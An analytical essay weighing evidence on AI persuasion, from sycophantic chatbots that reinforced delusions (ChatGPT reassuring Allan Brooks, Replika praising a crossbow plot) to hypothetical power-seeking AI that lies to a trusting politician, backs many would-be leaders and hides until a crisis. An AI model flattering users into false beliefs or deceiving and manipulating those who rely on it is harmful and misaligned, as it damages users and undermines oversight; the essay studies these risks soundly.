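Linch concludes more broadly that current AI systems are somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion, and gives more weight to their apparent lack of influence in the world than to the experiments. Linch disagrees with the experimenters partly because Linch's definition of persuasion includes building relationships, capturing attention and inventing new ideologies, which none of the experiments tested. An AI could beat champion debaters at nine-minute arguments and still be poor at all three.

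Critics have also looked for influence in foreign propaganda. Tadepalli notes that OpenAI's first report on covert operations using ChatGPT described five operations, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Some had the model write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But OpenAI can only report the operations it catches, and those that attract little notice from real people may also be the clumsiest. The report is from 2024, and most of the operations published posts and articles rather than holding conversations.

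Tadepalli adds that he sees many automated accounts on social media and no sign that they persuade anyone. But he would not recognise a good one as automated. The Zurich researchers wrote that in four months no forum user had said they suspected that AI was writing the team's comments.

Hundreds of millions of people already give chatbots their attention, which seems the best reason to doubt that attention will remain a bottleneck. Someone who controls a chatbot can reach its users without having to seek them out. Kalla's experiment tested one way of exploiting this access and found very little effect over eight weeks, but it did not involve people who had come to treat the chatbot as a confidant.

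### Delusions and attachments

Such people can come to believe strange things even when nobody is trying to persuade them. Companies train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and users tend to rate agreement highly, so the models learn to tell people what they want to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering.

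In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (The New York Times, 2025) describes the next 21 days, in which he spent about 300 hours talking to it. ChatGPT told him that his remarks about numbers amounted to a new kind of mathematics, and then that this mathematics could break the encryption that protects the internet. Brooks had no history of mental illness. He asked more than 50 times whether he was deluding himself, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. He wrote to warn security agencies. He gave up the belief after describing his discovery to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which told him it was almost certainly not real.

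Brooks later sued OpenAI, so he has an interest in blaming it, but the transcript supports his account. He checked the chatbot's claims repeatedly, as Mercier would expect, so he wasn't simply credulous. But he checked them with the chatbot itself, and he changed his mind when another source gave him a good reason.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Jared Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in about a fifth of their messages. Such messages, and declarations of romantic interest, were much more common in longer conversations. The researchers could not tell whether these messages kept people talking or whether talking for longer led to more of them.

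Some people become attached to an AI without intending to. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues analysed popular posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community for people with AI partners, in *"My Boyfriend is AI"* (2025). More of the posts described a relationship that grew out of ordinary use, such as help with a project, than one the user had sought. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

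Other users formed groups around personas that their chatbots had adopted. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez describes hundreds of Reddit posts from people whose chatbots, mostly running on GPT-4o, claimed to have awakened. The personas often talked about spirals and recursion. Their users published manifestos and campaigned for AI rights, and some posted texts meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots. Lopez thought these users were especially likely to be interested in mysticism, use psychedelic drugs heavily or have a history of mental illness. If so, the groups partly reflect a selection effect. She also relied on public posts, so we can learn little from her account about how many people believed any of it or for how long.

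### Causing a belief or reinforcing it

On Christmas Day 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he had come to kill the Queen. Earlier that month he had created a chatbot companion called Sarai on the app Replika, and he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with it, many of them sexual. When he told Sarai he was an assassin, it said it was impressed. When he said his purpose was to kill the Queen, it called this wise. It also assured him that he would succeed.

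Sarai didn't give Chail the idea of an assassination, though people often cite the case as one in which a chatbot talked a man into attempting one. He saw the killing as revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which British troops shot hundreds of Indians, and he had tried to get close to the royal family by applying for jobs with the military police and the Guards. Mr Justice Hilliard, who sentenced him to nine years in October 2023, found that he had had homicidal thoughts, and acted on them, before he became psychotic. Sarai may have kept him from dropping the plan, since it was the only companion he could discuss it with and it never objected. Nobody can say whether he would have gone to Windsor without it.

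Brooks is a much clearer case of a chatbot causing a belief. He had no theory of mathematics before he asked about pi, and ChatGPT supplied both the praise and many of the claims. Most reported cases are harder to classify because the person was already ill, lonely or looking for a revelation. A chatbot can still do such a person serious harm, since a hundred hours of agreement can turn a suspicion that a friend would have laughed off into a conviction.

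The figures on how common this is don't separate cause from reinforcement either. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With some 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. But the World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia alone affects about one person in 345, or 0.29%. If ChatGPT's users had schizophrenia at the same rate as everyone else, more than two million of them would have had it even if ChatGPT had no effect. Without a comparison group, the 0.07% can't show whether ChatGPT added to the number of people with psychosis or mania.

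In Denmark, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and his colleagues searched the medical records of about 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose use of chatbots had possibly harmed them, most often by worsening a delusion. This is almost certainly an undercount, because it includes only patients who mentioned a chatbot to a clinician who wrote it down. These patients were already receiving psychiatric care, so the study provides little evidence about people like Brooks.

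In Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used an AI system to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's own model. They found that about one in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality, typically because Claude had confirmed a far-fetched theory. This rate measures potential for harm, since the researchers could not see what people believed afterwards. It also doesn't show how many people were affected, because one person whose beliefs grew steadily more distorted might account for many conversations.

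Experiments show that flattery can strengthen a belief someone already holds. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering LLM or a non-flattering one. Those who got the flattering LLM became more certain that they had been in the right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also trusted the LLM more and were more eager to use it again.

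Evidence that chatbots cause loneliness or dependence is weaker. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial in which they randomly assigned 981 people a type of chatbot and a subject of conversation. Those who used the chatbot most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. However, participants chose how much to use it, and people who are becoming lonely may turn to a chatbot for company. No ethics committee would let researchers expose people to weeks of flattery to see whether they become delusional, so the best evidence on delusions like Brooks's will probably still come from transcripts.

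## Does the history carry over to AI?

Allan Brooks talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours in three weeks, far longer than a guest spent at a Moonie weekend workshop. Someone who uses a chatbot this heavily has more in common with a recruit or a pupil than with a person glancing at a leaflet. Some writers therefore expect AI to change beliefs as churches, armies and schools have done. The reasoning is roughly this:

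1. People's deepest beliefs and loyalties depend largely on their social surroundings.
2. Organised groups have changed those surroundings, and many people's beliefs changed as a result.
3. AI systems can supply whatever it was in those surroundings that changed people.
4. So AI systems could change many people's beliefs.

Plenty of evidence suggests that people's surroundings affect what they believe. Most people keep the religion they grew up with, and Norwegian recruits' opinions of women depended partly on who shared their room. But the same evidence suggests that an AI system would have to compete with everything else around a person. The differences between the recruits disappeared after the army moved them to new squads, and German-American parents worked at home against the aims of English-only schools.

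History also makes organised persuasion look easier than it was, because people mostly study the groups that succeeded, and a sect that dies with its founder leaves few records. Even the Unification Church, famous for its recruiting, kept only about one in 25 of its London workshop guests for two years. Some of the most successful organisations, such as the PLA, changed what people did more than what they thought. This suggests that an AI system with an army behind it could make people obey, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the system could convince them.

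### What an AI system could supply

The claim that AI can supply whatever changed people is the hardest to assess, because the historical groups used many kinds of influence at once. In the table, an "institution" is a government, school, employer or company that deploys the AI system.

| Case | People | Duration | Control of information | Peer contact | Material reward | Coercion | Cost of leaving |
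| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bennington College | Students | Up to 4 years | Slight | Constant | None | None | Friends, degree |
| Nationalist captives in the PLA | Mostly young men | Months to years | Almost total | Constant | Food, land for the family | Strong | No money or way home |
| American prisoners in Korea | Soldiers | Up to about 2 years | Strong | Constant, but with informers | Food, cigarettes, mail | Strong | Could not leave |
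| Norwegian recruits | Young men | 8 weeks | Slight | Constant | None | Military discipline | Could not leave |
| Christianity before 312 | All ages | Years or a lifetime | Slight | Friends and family | Little | Mostly against joining | Fellow believers |
| Islam in medieval Egypt | Families | Generations | Slight at first | Grew over time | Lower tax | Tax on those who refused | Death penalty |
| Unification Church | Mostly young adults | A weekend to several years | Strong at workshops | Constant | None | Little | Rose over time |
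| Nazi schools and Hitler Youth | Children | Years | Strong | Classmates | Good marks | Compulsory | Could not leave |
| New Chinese textbooks | Teenagers | 3 years | Strong | Classmates | University place | Compulsory exam | University place |
| Could an AI system supply it? | Adults alone, young children mostly through an institution | Alone | Through an institution | Conversation alone, groups through an institution, a human friend not at all | Mostly through an institution | Threats alone, force through an institution | Attachment alone, the rest through an institution |

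Coercion doesn't seem to have made beliefs last. The American prisoners were under far more pressure than the Bennington students, yet changed their beliefs far less. But most of these influences occurred together, so the table can't show how much each one contributed. Only the studies of Norwegian recruits and Chinese textbooks come close to isolating one. An AI system could write such a textbook, but in both cases an institution had already made people take part for weeks or years.

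An AI system can by itself spend a lot of time with people, if they want to talk to it. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) describe Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot whose conversations averaged 23 turns in its developer's study, compared with nine for text conversations between people. They expect companions like this to carry advertising and eventually political messages. For example, a virtual girlfriend might ask a user what he thought of a televised debate and then cast doubt on one candidate.

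AI can also imitate a crowd. Burtell and Woodside point out that governments already pay people to post praise online to make their policies look popular, and that AI would make this much cheaper. Asch's participants resisted a majority far better when they had one ally, so a crowd of automated accounts would probably have the most influence on someone who never hears a friend disagree with it. It would probably have little influence on someone who suspects the accounts are automated.

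Friends mattered in nearly all of these cases, however, and an AI system can't be a human friend. It can't fight beside a soldier or raise children with a convert. It could bring together people who would do these things, much as the Reddit users formed groups around their chatbots' personas, but those people would then do part of the persuading.

Leaving a chatbot is also easier than leaving a church. However, *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites research in which emotional appeals when users said goodbye kept them talking to AI companions for longer. Some users do grieve when a company withdraws a model, but unlike some long-serving Moonies, they still have their savings, jobs and families. An employer or a government could make leaving harder by requiring people to use a particular system.

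### Companions and tutors

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would be superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, as Tadepalli recalls. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay the AI researcher Beth Barnes wrote before ChatGPT existed, argues in more detail for taking the possibility seriously. Barnes accepts much of the sceptics' evidence. She agrees that canvassing has small effects, and that evolution should have left people hard to manipulate in a short meeting with someone they have no reason to trust.

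She thinks persuasion has been weak mainly because personal attention is scarce. A campaign gets a few minutes with each voter, while a husband or wife has years. An AI companion or assistant that people use every day could spend as much time with each of millions of people as a spouse does. No single conversation would need to change anyone's mind permanently, as long as people trusted the AI above other sources and came back before the effect wore off.

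Barnes gave rough odds, which she called "very made-up", that various systems would be possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She gave 30% to a companion that half of people would bond with over some months, and whose opinions would influence them as much as a charismatic partner's. She also gave 30% to an assistant that half of people would come to trust more than their friends on questions they couldn't check. She gave 15% to an AI system that could win that kind of trust from half of people even after a warning that it might be lying.

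Companies could also train an AI persuader on far more conversations than any missionary has had. Barnes calculates that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute conversations. That is over 500 times as many as Hackenburg and colleagues used to train the system that chose the most persuasive replies. But it is much easier to ask people what they think straight after a conversation than to find out what they believe a year later. A system trained on those immediate answers might become very good at producing opinions that don't last.

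The historical cases fit Barnes's emphasis on time better than fears of a single irresistible message. But they don't show that long conversations with just any source are enough to persuade people. He Rui's instructors spent hours with him every day, but they also fed him and taught his whole squad the same things. Users had Kalla's chatbot for eight weeks and their views changed very little, though it was an assistant that argued only when one policy came up.

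Barnes is at least as worried that AI will make people keep the beliefs they have. Parents could choose a tutor that teaches only their views, and believers could talk every day to a virtual preacher that helps them stay faithful. Sycophantic assistants would argue well for whatever each user already thinks. None of this requires converting anyone, and families and churches have long been better at keeping members than at winning new ones. If AI had this effect, ideologies that tell followers to shut out other views would lose fewer people and could grow at the expense of the rest.

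Children are the obvious group to worry about, since they have fewer beliefs to defend. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a blog essay about an AI system that tries to gain power, suggests that such a system could target children, as religions have done, if adults proved too hard to persuade. The Nazi and Chinese schools suggest that children can absorb political beliefs, but growing up under the Nazis made committed antisemitism only about 4 to 6 percentage points more common decades later, even though the schools had children all day and could threaten them with punishment. An AI tutor would normally need permission from a school or parent. In the scenario Barnes thought most likely, authoritarian states' AI tutors are only slightly better at indoctrination than the teachers they replace.

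### Influencing a few people

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a power-seeking AI system wouldn't need to persuade most people. Some users have already damaged their lives for the sake of a chatbot's persona, and it argues that better systems would probably attract people who are less vulnerable. Such a system could back many ambitious humans at once and concentrate on those who made progress. If it backed 100 would-be leaders and each had an independent 1% chance of taking over a country, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

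This assumes that the attempts are independent. Exposing one would put everyone on guard against the others, and leaders in the same country would compete for the same followers. A friend of the essay's author thinks there is something like an efficient market for power, in which other people also want power and so notice and resist anyone who starts to gain it. The essay replies that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon overcame that resistance, and that dictators' unusual ambition shows their success wasn't pure luck. But many ambitious people fail, so success among the ambitious may still depend mostly on circumstances. An AI system could wait for a crisis, though it would have to avoid discovery while it waited.

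The people most attached to chatbots are also not necessarily useful to one. Brooks's warnings to security agencies, for example, gave nobody any power. A reader who commented on the essay imagined an AI system winning the loyalty of engineers and security experts and getting them to trust each other through it, but observed that these people seemed unusually resistant to such attachments.

A more serious possibility is that AI persuades officials who use it for advice. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical politician whose AI adviser has been right for months. He once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and emergency repairs then cost his state $40 million. Now it tells him, falsely, that a human adviser he has known for years is undermining him. His chief of staff has noticed similar signs, and a think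 tank's report seems to confirm them. He doesn't realise that the same AI system is the source of most of this evidence. When he asks for the case against the accusation, it gives him the weakest arguments it can find.

The essay claims only that the politician would accept something false but plausible from a source that had earned his trust, not that an AI system could persuade him of anything, such as that 1 + 1 = 3. Open vigilance would do little to stop this, because it partly consists of relying on sources with a good record. An adviser who intends to lie once, about something important, has the same record as an honest one until the lie. Governments are already adopting AI. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the chatbot Grok would operate alongside Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network.

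The difficulty of getting people's attention doesn't protect officials either, because they ask for the advice. A few people can also be enough, as when a small group of politicians made Hitler chancellor. We therefore can't learn much about this danger from the record of mass persuasion. It matters more whether officials have other advisers who don't depend on the same system, and whether anyone would check the advice before acting on it. The essay recommends preventing copies of an AI system from sharing a large memory across government, to make it harder for them to coordinate a lie.

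### Persuasion that serves people's interests

Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that it is easiest to persuade someone to do something that is in their interest, because you can then prove that it is with true evidence. An AI system could be better than any human at finding actions that benefit both the person and whoever controls the system. Binder thinks this sets a lower bound on how persuasive AI could become, and that for intelligent enough systems the bound is far above human ability.

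His main example is Lyndon Johnson, who became leader of the Democrats in the US Senate in the 1950s. The position had little formal power. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as tradable and persuaded senators to swap them so that each got something they valued more. They then owed him favours. He also brokered votes, campaign money and help with local projects. Many senators disliked and distrusted him. An AI system that knew what millions of people wanted could arrange far more such deals.

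Material interest played a large part in the historical cases, from the Egyptian poll tax to the PLA's meals. Mercier's theory gives no reason to expect people to resist this kind of persuasion, since a person who accepts a good offer has made no mistake. Binder points out that each person could gain from a deal with an AI system and still prefer that nobody had given it so much power. A person who refused alone would lose the benefit and hardly slow the system down.

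But a persuader needs something to offer. Johnson's office let him influence committee assignments. A chatbot without money or authority could give valuable advice, introduce people to each other and solve their problems, but it would need an institution's help to hand out jobs or land. Binder's argument is also about getting people to act rather than changing their beliefs. The Egyptian converts' children may have become sincere Muslims, but only after growing up in Muslim households.

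### Trust, rivals and the limits of a cult

If Mercier is right that people trust a source only for particular purposes, someone who relies on an assistant for spreadsheets might still ignore its views on immigration. This is a good objection to the idea that any popular chatbot could become a political guide. The objection is weaker when the AI has a record on the same kind of question, as the politician's adviser had. In the experiments, people also changed their opinions, at least for a while, when an unfamiliar AI gave them enough facts.

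A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* raised a different doubt, that it should be harder for AI to surpass people at persuasion than at mathematics, because human minds evolved under heavy pressure to persuade each other but hardly any to do mathematics. AI's win in the contest with champion debaters partly answers this, though the conversations were typed, which gave AI the advantage of speed.

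Some sceptics doubt that anyone could create a cult that attracts people who would normally never join one, and no founder has managed it. Others reply that the best anyone has done so far doesn't prove a limit, and that Hitler went from a party of a few dozen members to ruling Germany. No known law limits persuasion to what humans have achieved, but Hitler is a poor example of irresistible speech because his rallies barely changed the vote.

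An AI system could try to get around the problem by offering each person a different cult, suited to that person's wishes. But it would then lose the friendships between members that made the historical groups strong. Each convert would have no fellow believers, and their family would think the belief absurd.

Rival AI systems might also cancel each other out. A voter who heard one chatbot's case for a tax could ask another for the case against it, and the corrections in the conspiracy experiments worked well. Binder adds that competing systems would have to make people better offers. He doubts that competition would last, because the system that found the best deals could use its gains to find still better ones. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* raises the more immediate problem that a rival system may never see the lie. Even if it did,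 an official whose two trusted AI advisers contradicted each other might just pick the one he preferred. Officials who distrusted all such advice might lose ground to colleagues who accepted it and worked faster.

Rival persuaders protect people most when the same person listens to both sides, as voters do in a general election, and much less when someone talks to a single AI companion every night. The PLA, the Chinese camps and the Moonie workshops all kept out competing views, and a person who relies on one chatbot may shut them out himself.

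### How far a campaign could move voters

Some writers think the main obstacle is getting people's attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* draws on the political scientist John Zaller's observation that people must receive a message before they can accept it. Suppose 5% of voters agree to talk with a campaign's chatbot, and the conversation moves them by 21 percentage points, the effect of the single open conversation in Kalla's experiment. The electorate then moves by 0.05 × 21, or about 1 point.

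Allowing for fading and for an opposing campaign, the gain is

gain = r × (u × d − v × c)

Here u is the share of voters who talk to the campaign's chatbot, and d is its effect on them in points. The opponent's chatbot reaches a share v of voters and moves them c points in the other direction. The share of both effects that remains on election day is r. The formula assumes that the effects add up and fade at the same speed.

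| Assumption | Calculation | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 5% × 21 | 1.05 |
| Uptake of 20% | 20% × 21 | 4.2 |
| Uptake of 1.2% | 1.2% × 21 | 0.25 |
| A third to a half of the effect remains | 5% × 21 × (1/3 to 1/2) | 0.35 to 0.53 |
| 15% of the effect remains | 5% × 21 × 15% | 0.16 |
| The conversation moves people by 4 points | 5% × 4 | 0.2 |
| An equally persuasive opponent reaches 4% | (5% − 4%) × 21 | 0.21 |

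The 1.2% uptake comes from a Democratic firm that told CBS News it had sent over 3 million texts in the 2026 campaign and had over 35,000 conversations with voters. The firm counted texts rather than people, so if it texted some voters several times, a larger share of voters replied. Many of these conversations were probably much shorter than Kalla's.

Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that about half of the effect remained after a month in British experiments and a third in American ones. The 15% is roughly the share of the AI's effect that remained 5 to 10 months after the contest with debaters. Walter's *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025) found one of the more durable effects. AI reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points in one experiment, and the effect persisted for a month. Vanguard also reports that about one American in 25 switched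 candidate in the voter experiment, which is why the table includes an effect of 4 points. Kalla's 21-point effect concerned an economic policy, and voters are probably more attached to their choice of president.

Even the starting case is generous in one way, because Kalla's open conversation was with people he had recruited for an experiment, whereas many voters who agree to chat with a campaign already support it. If half of the 5% already agreed and the other half moved by 21 points, the gain would be only about 0.5 points. That is still not trivial, since it is about what Fox News added to the Republican vote in towns that received it.

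Repeated conversations could offset the fading. If one conversation moves people by d points, a share r of the effect survives each month, and they have another conversation every month, the effect just after each one approaches

d/(1 − r)

With d at 21 and r at a third, the effect is 31.5 points right after a conversation and falls to 10.5 just before the next. If 5% of voters had these conversations, the campaign's gain would vary between about 0.5 and 1.6 points. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which seems unlikely once someone has heard the main arguments. But the calculation shows why Barnes cares so much about whether people come back.

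Wide use can also make up for a weak effect. If every voter used a chatbot like Kalla's covert one, and it really moved opinion by 1 point, the electorate would move about as much as in the starting case.

The arithmetic also leaves out what the 5% say to everyone else. Suppose each newly persuaded person persuades m others on average, and each of those persuades m more. If m is less than 1, the total gain is the direct gain divided by 1 − m, so at m = 0.5 the 1 point becomes 2. If m is 1 or more, the opinion keeps spreading until it runs out of people who might accept it, and the initial uptake hardly matters. On Stark's assumptions, for example, Christians were only 0.002% of the empire in AD 40.

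The value of m must depend on the subject and on what people gain by spreading an idea. It was probably much higher for Nazi club members than for the Beijing students who read foreign news, or for people whom an AI had talked into a conspiracy theory. Burtell and Woodside note that AI could spread ideas faster by reaching millions of people directly, without waiting for each to persuade the next. Experiments on AI persuasion have barely begun to measure whether those people would then persuade others.
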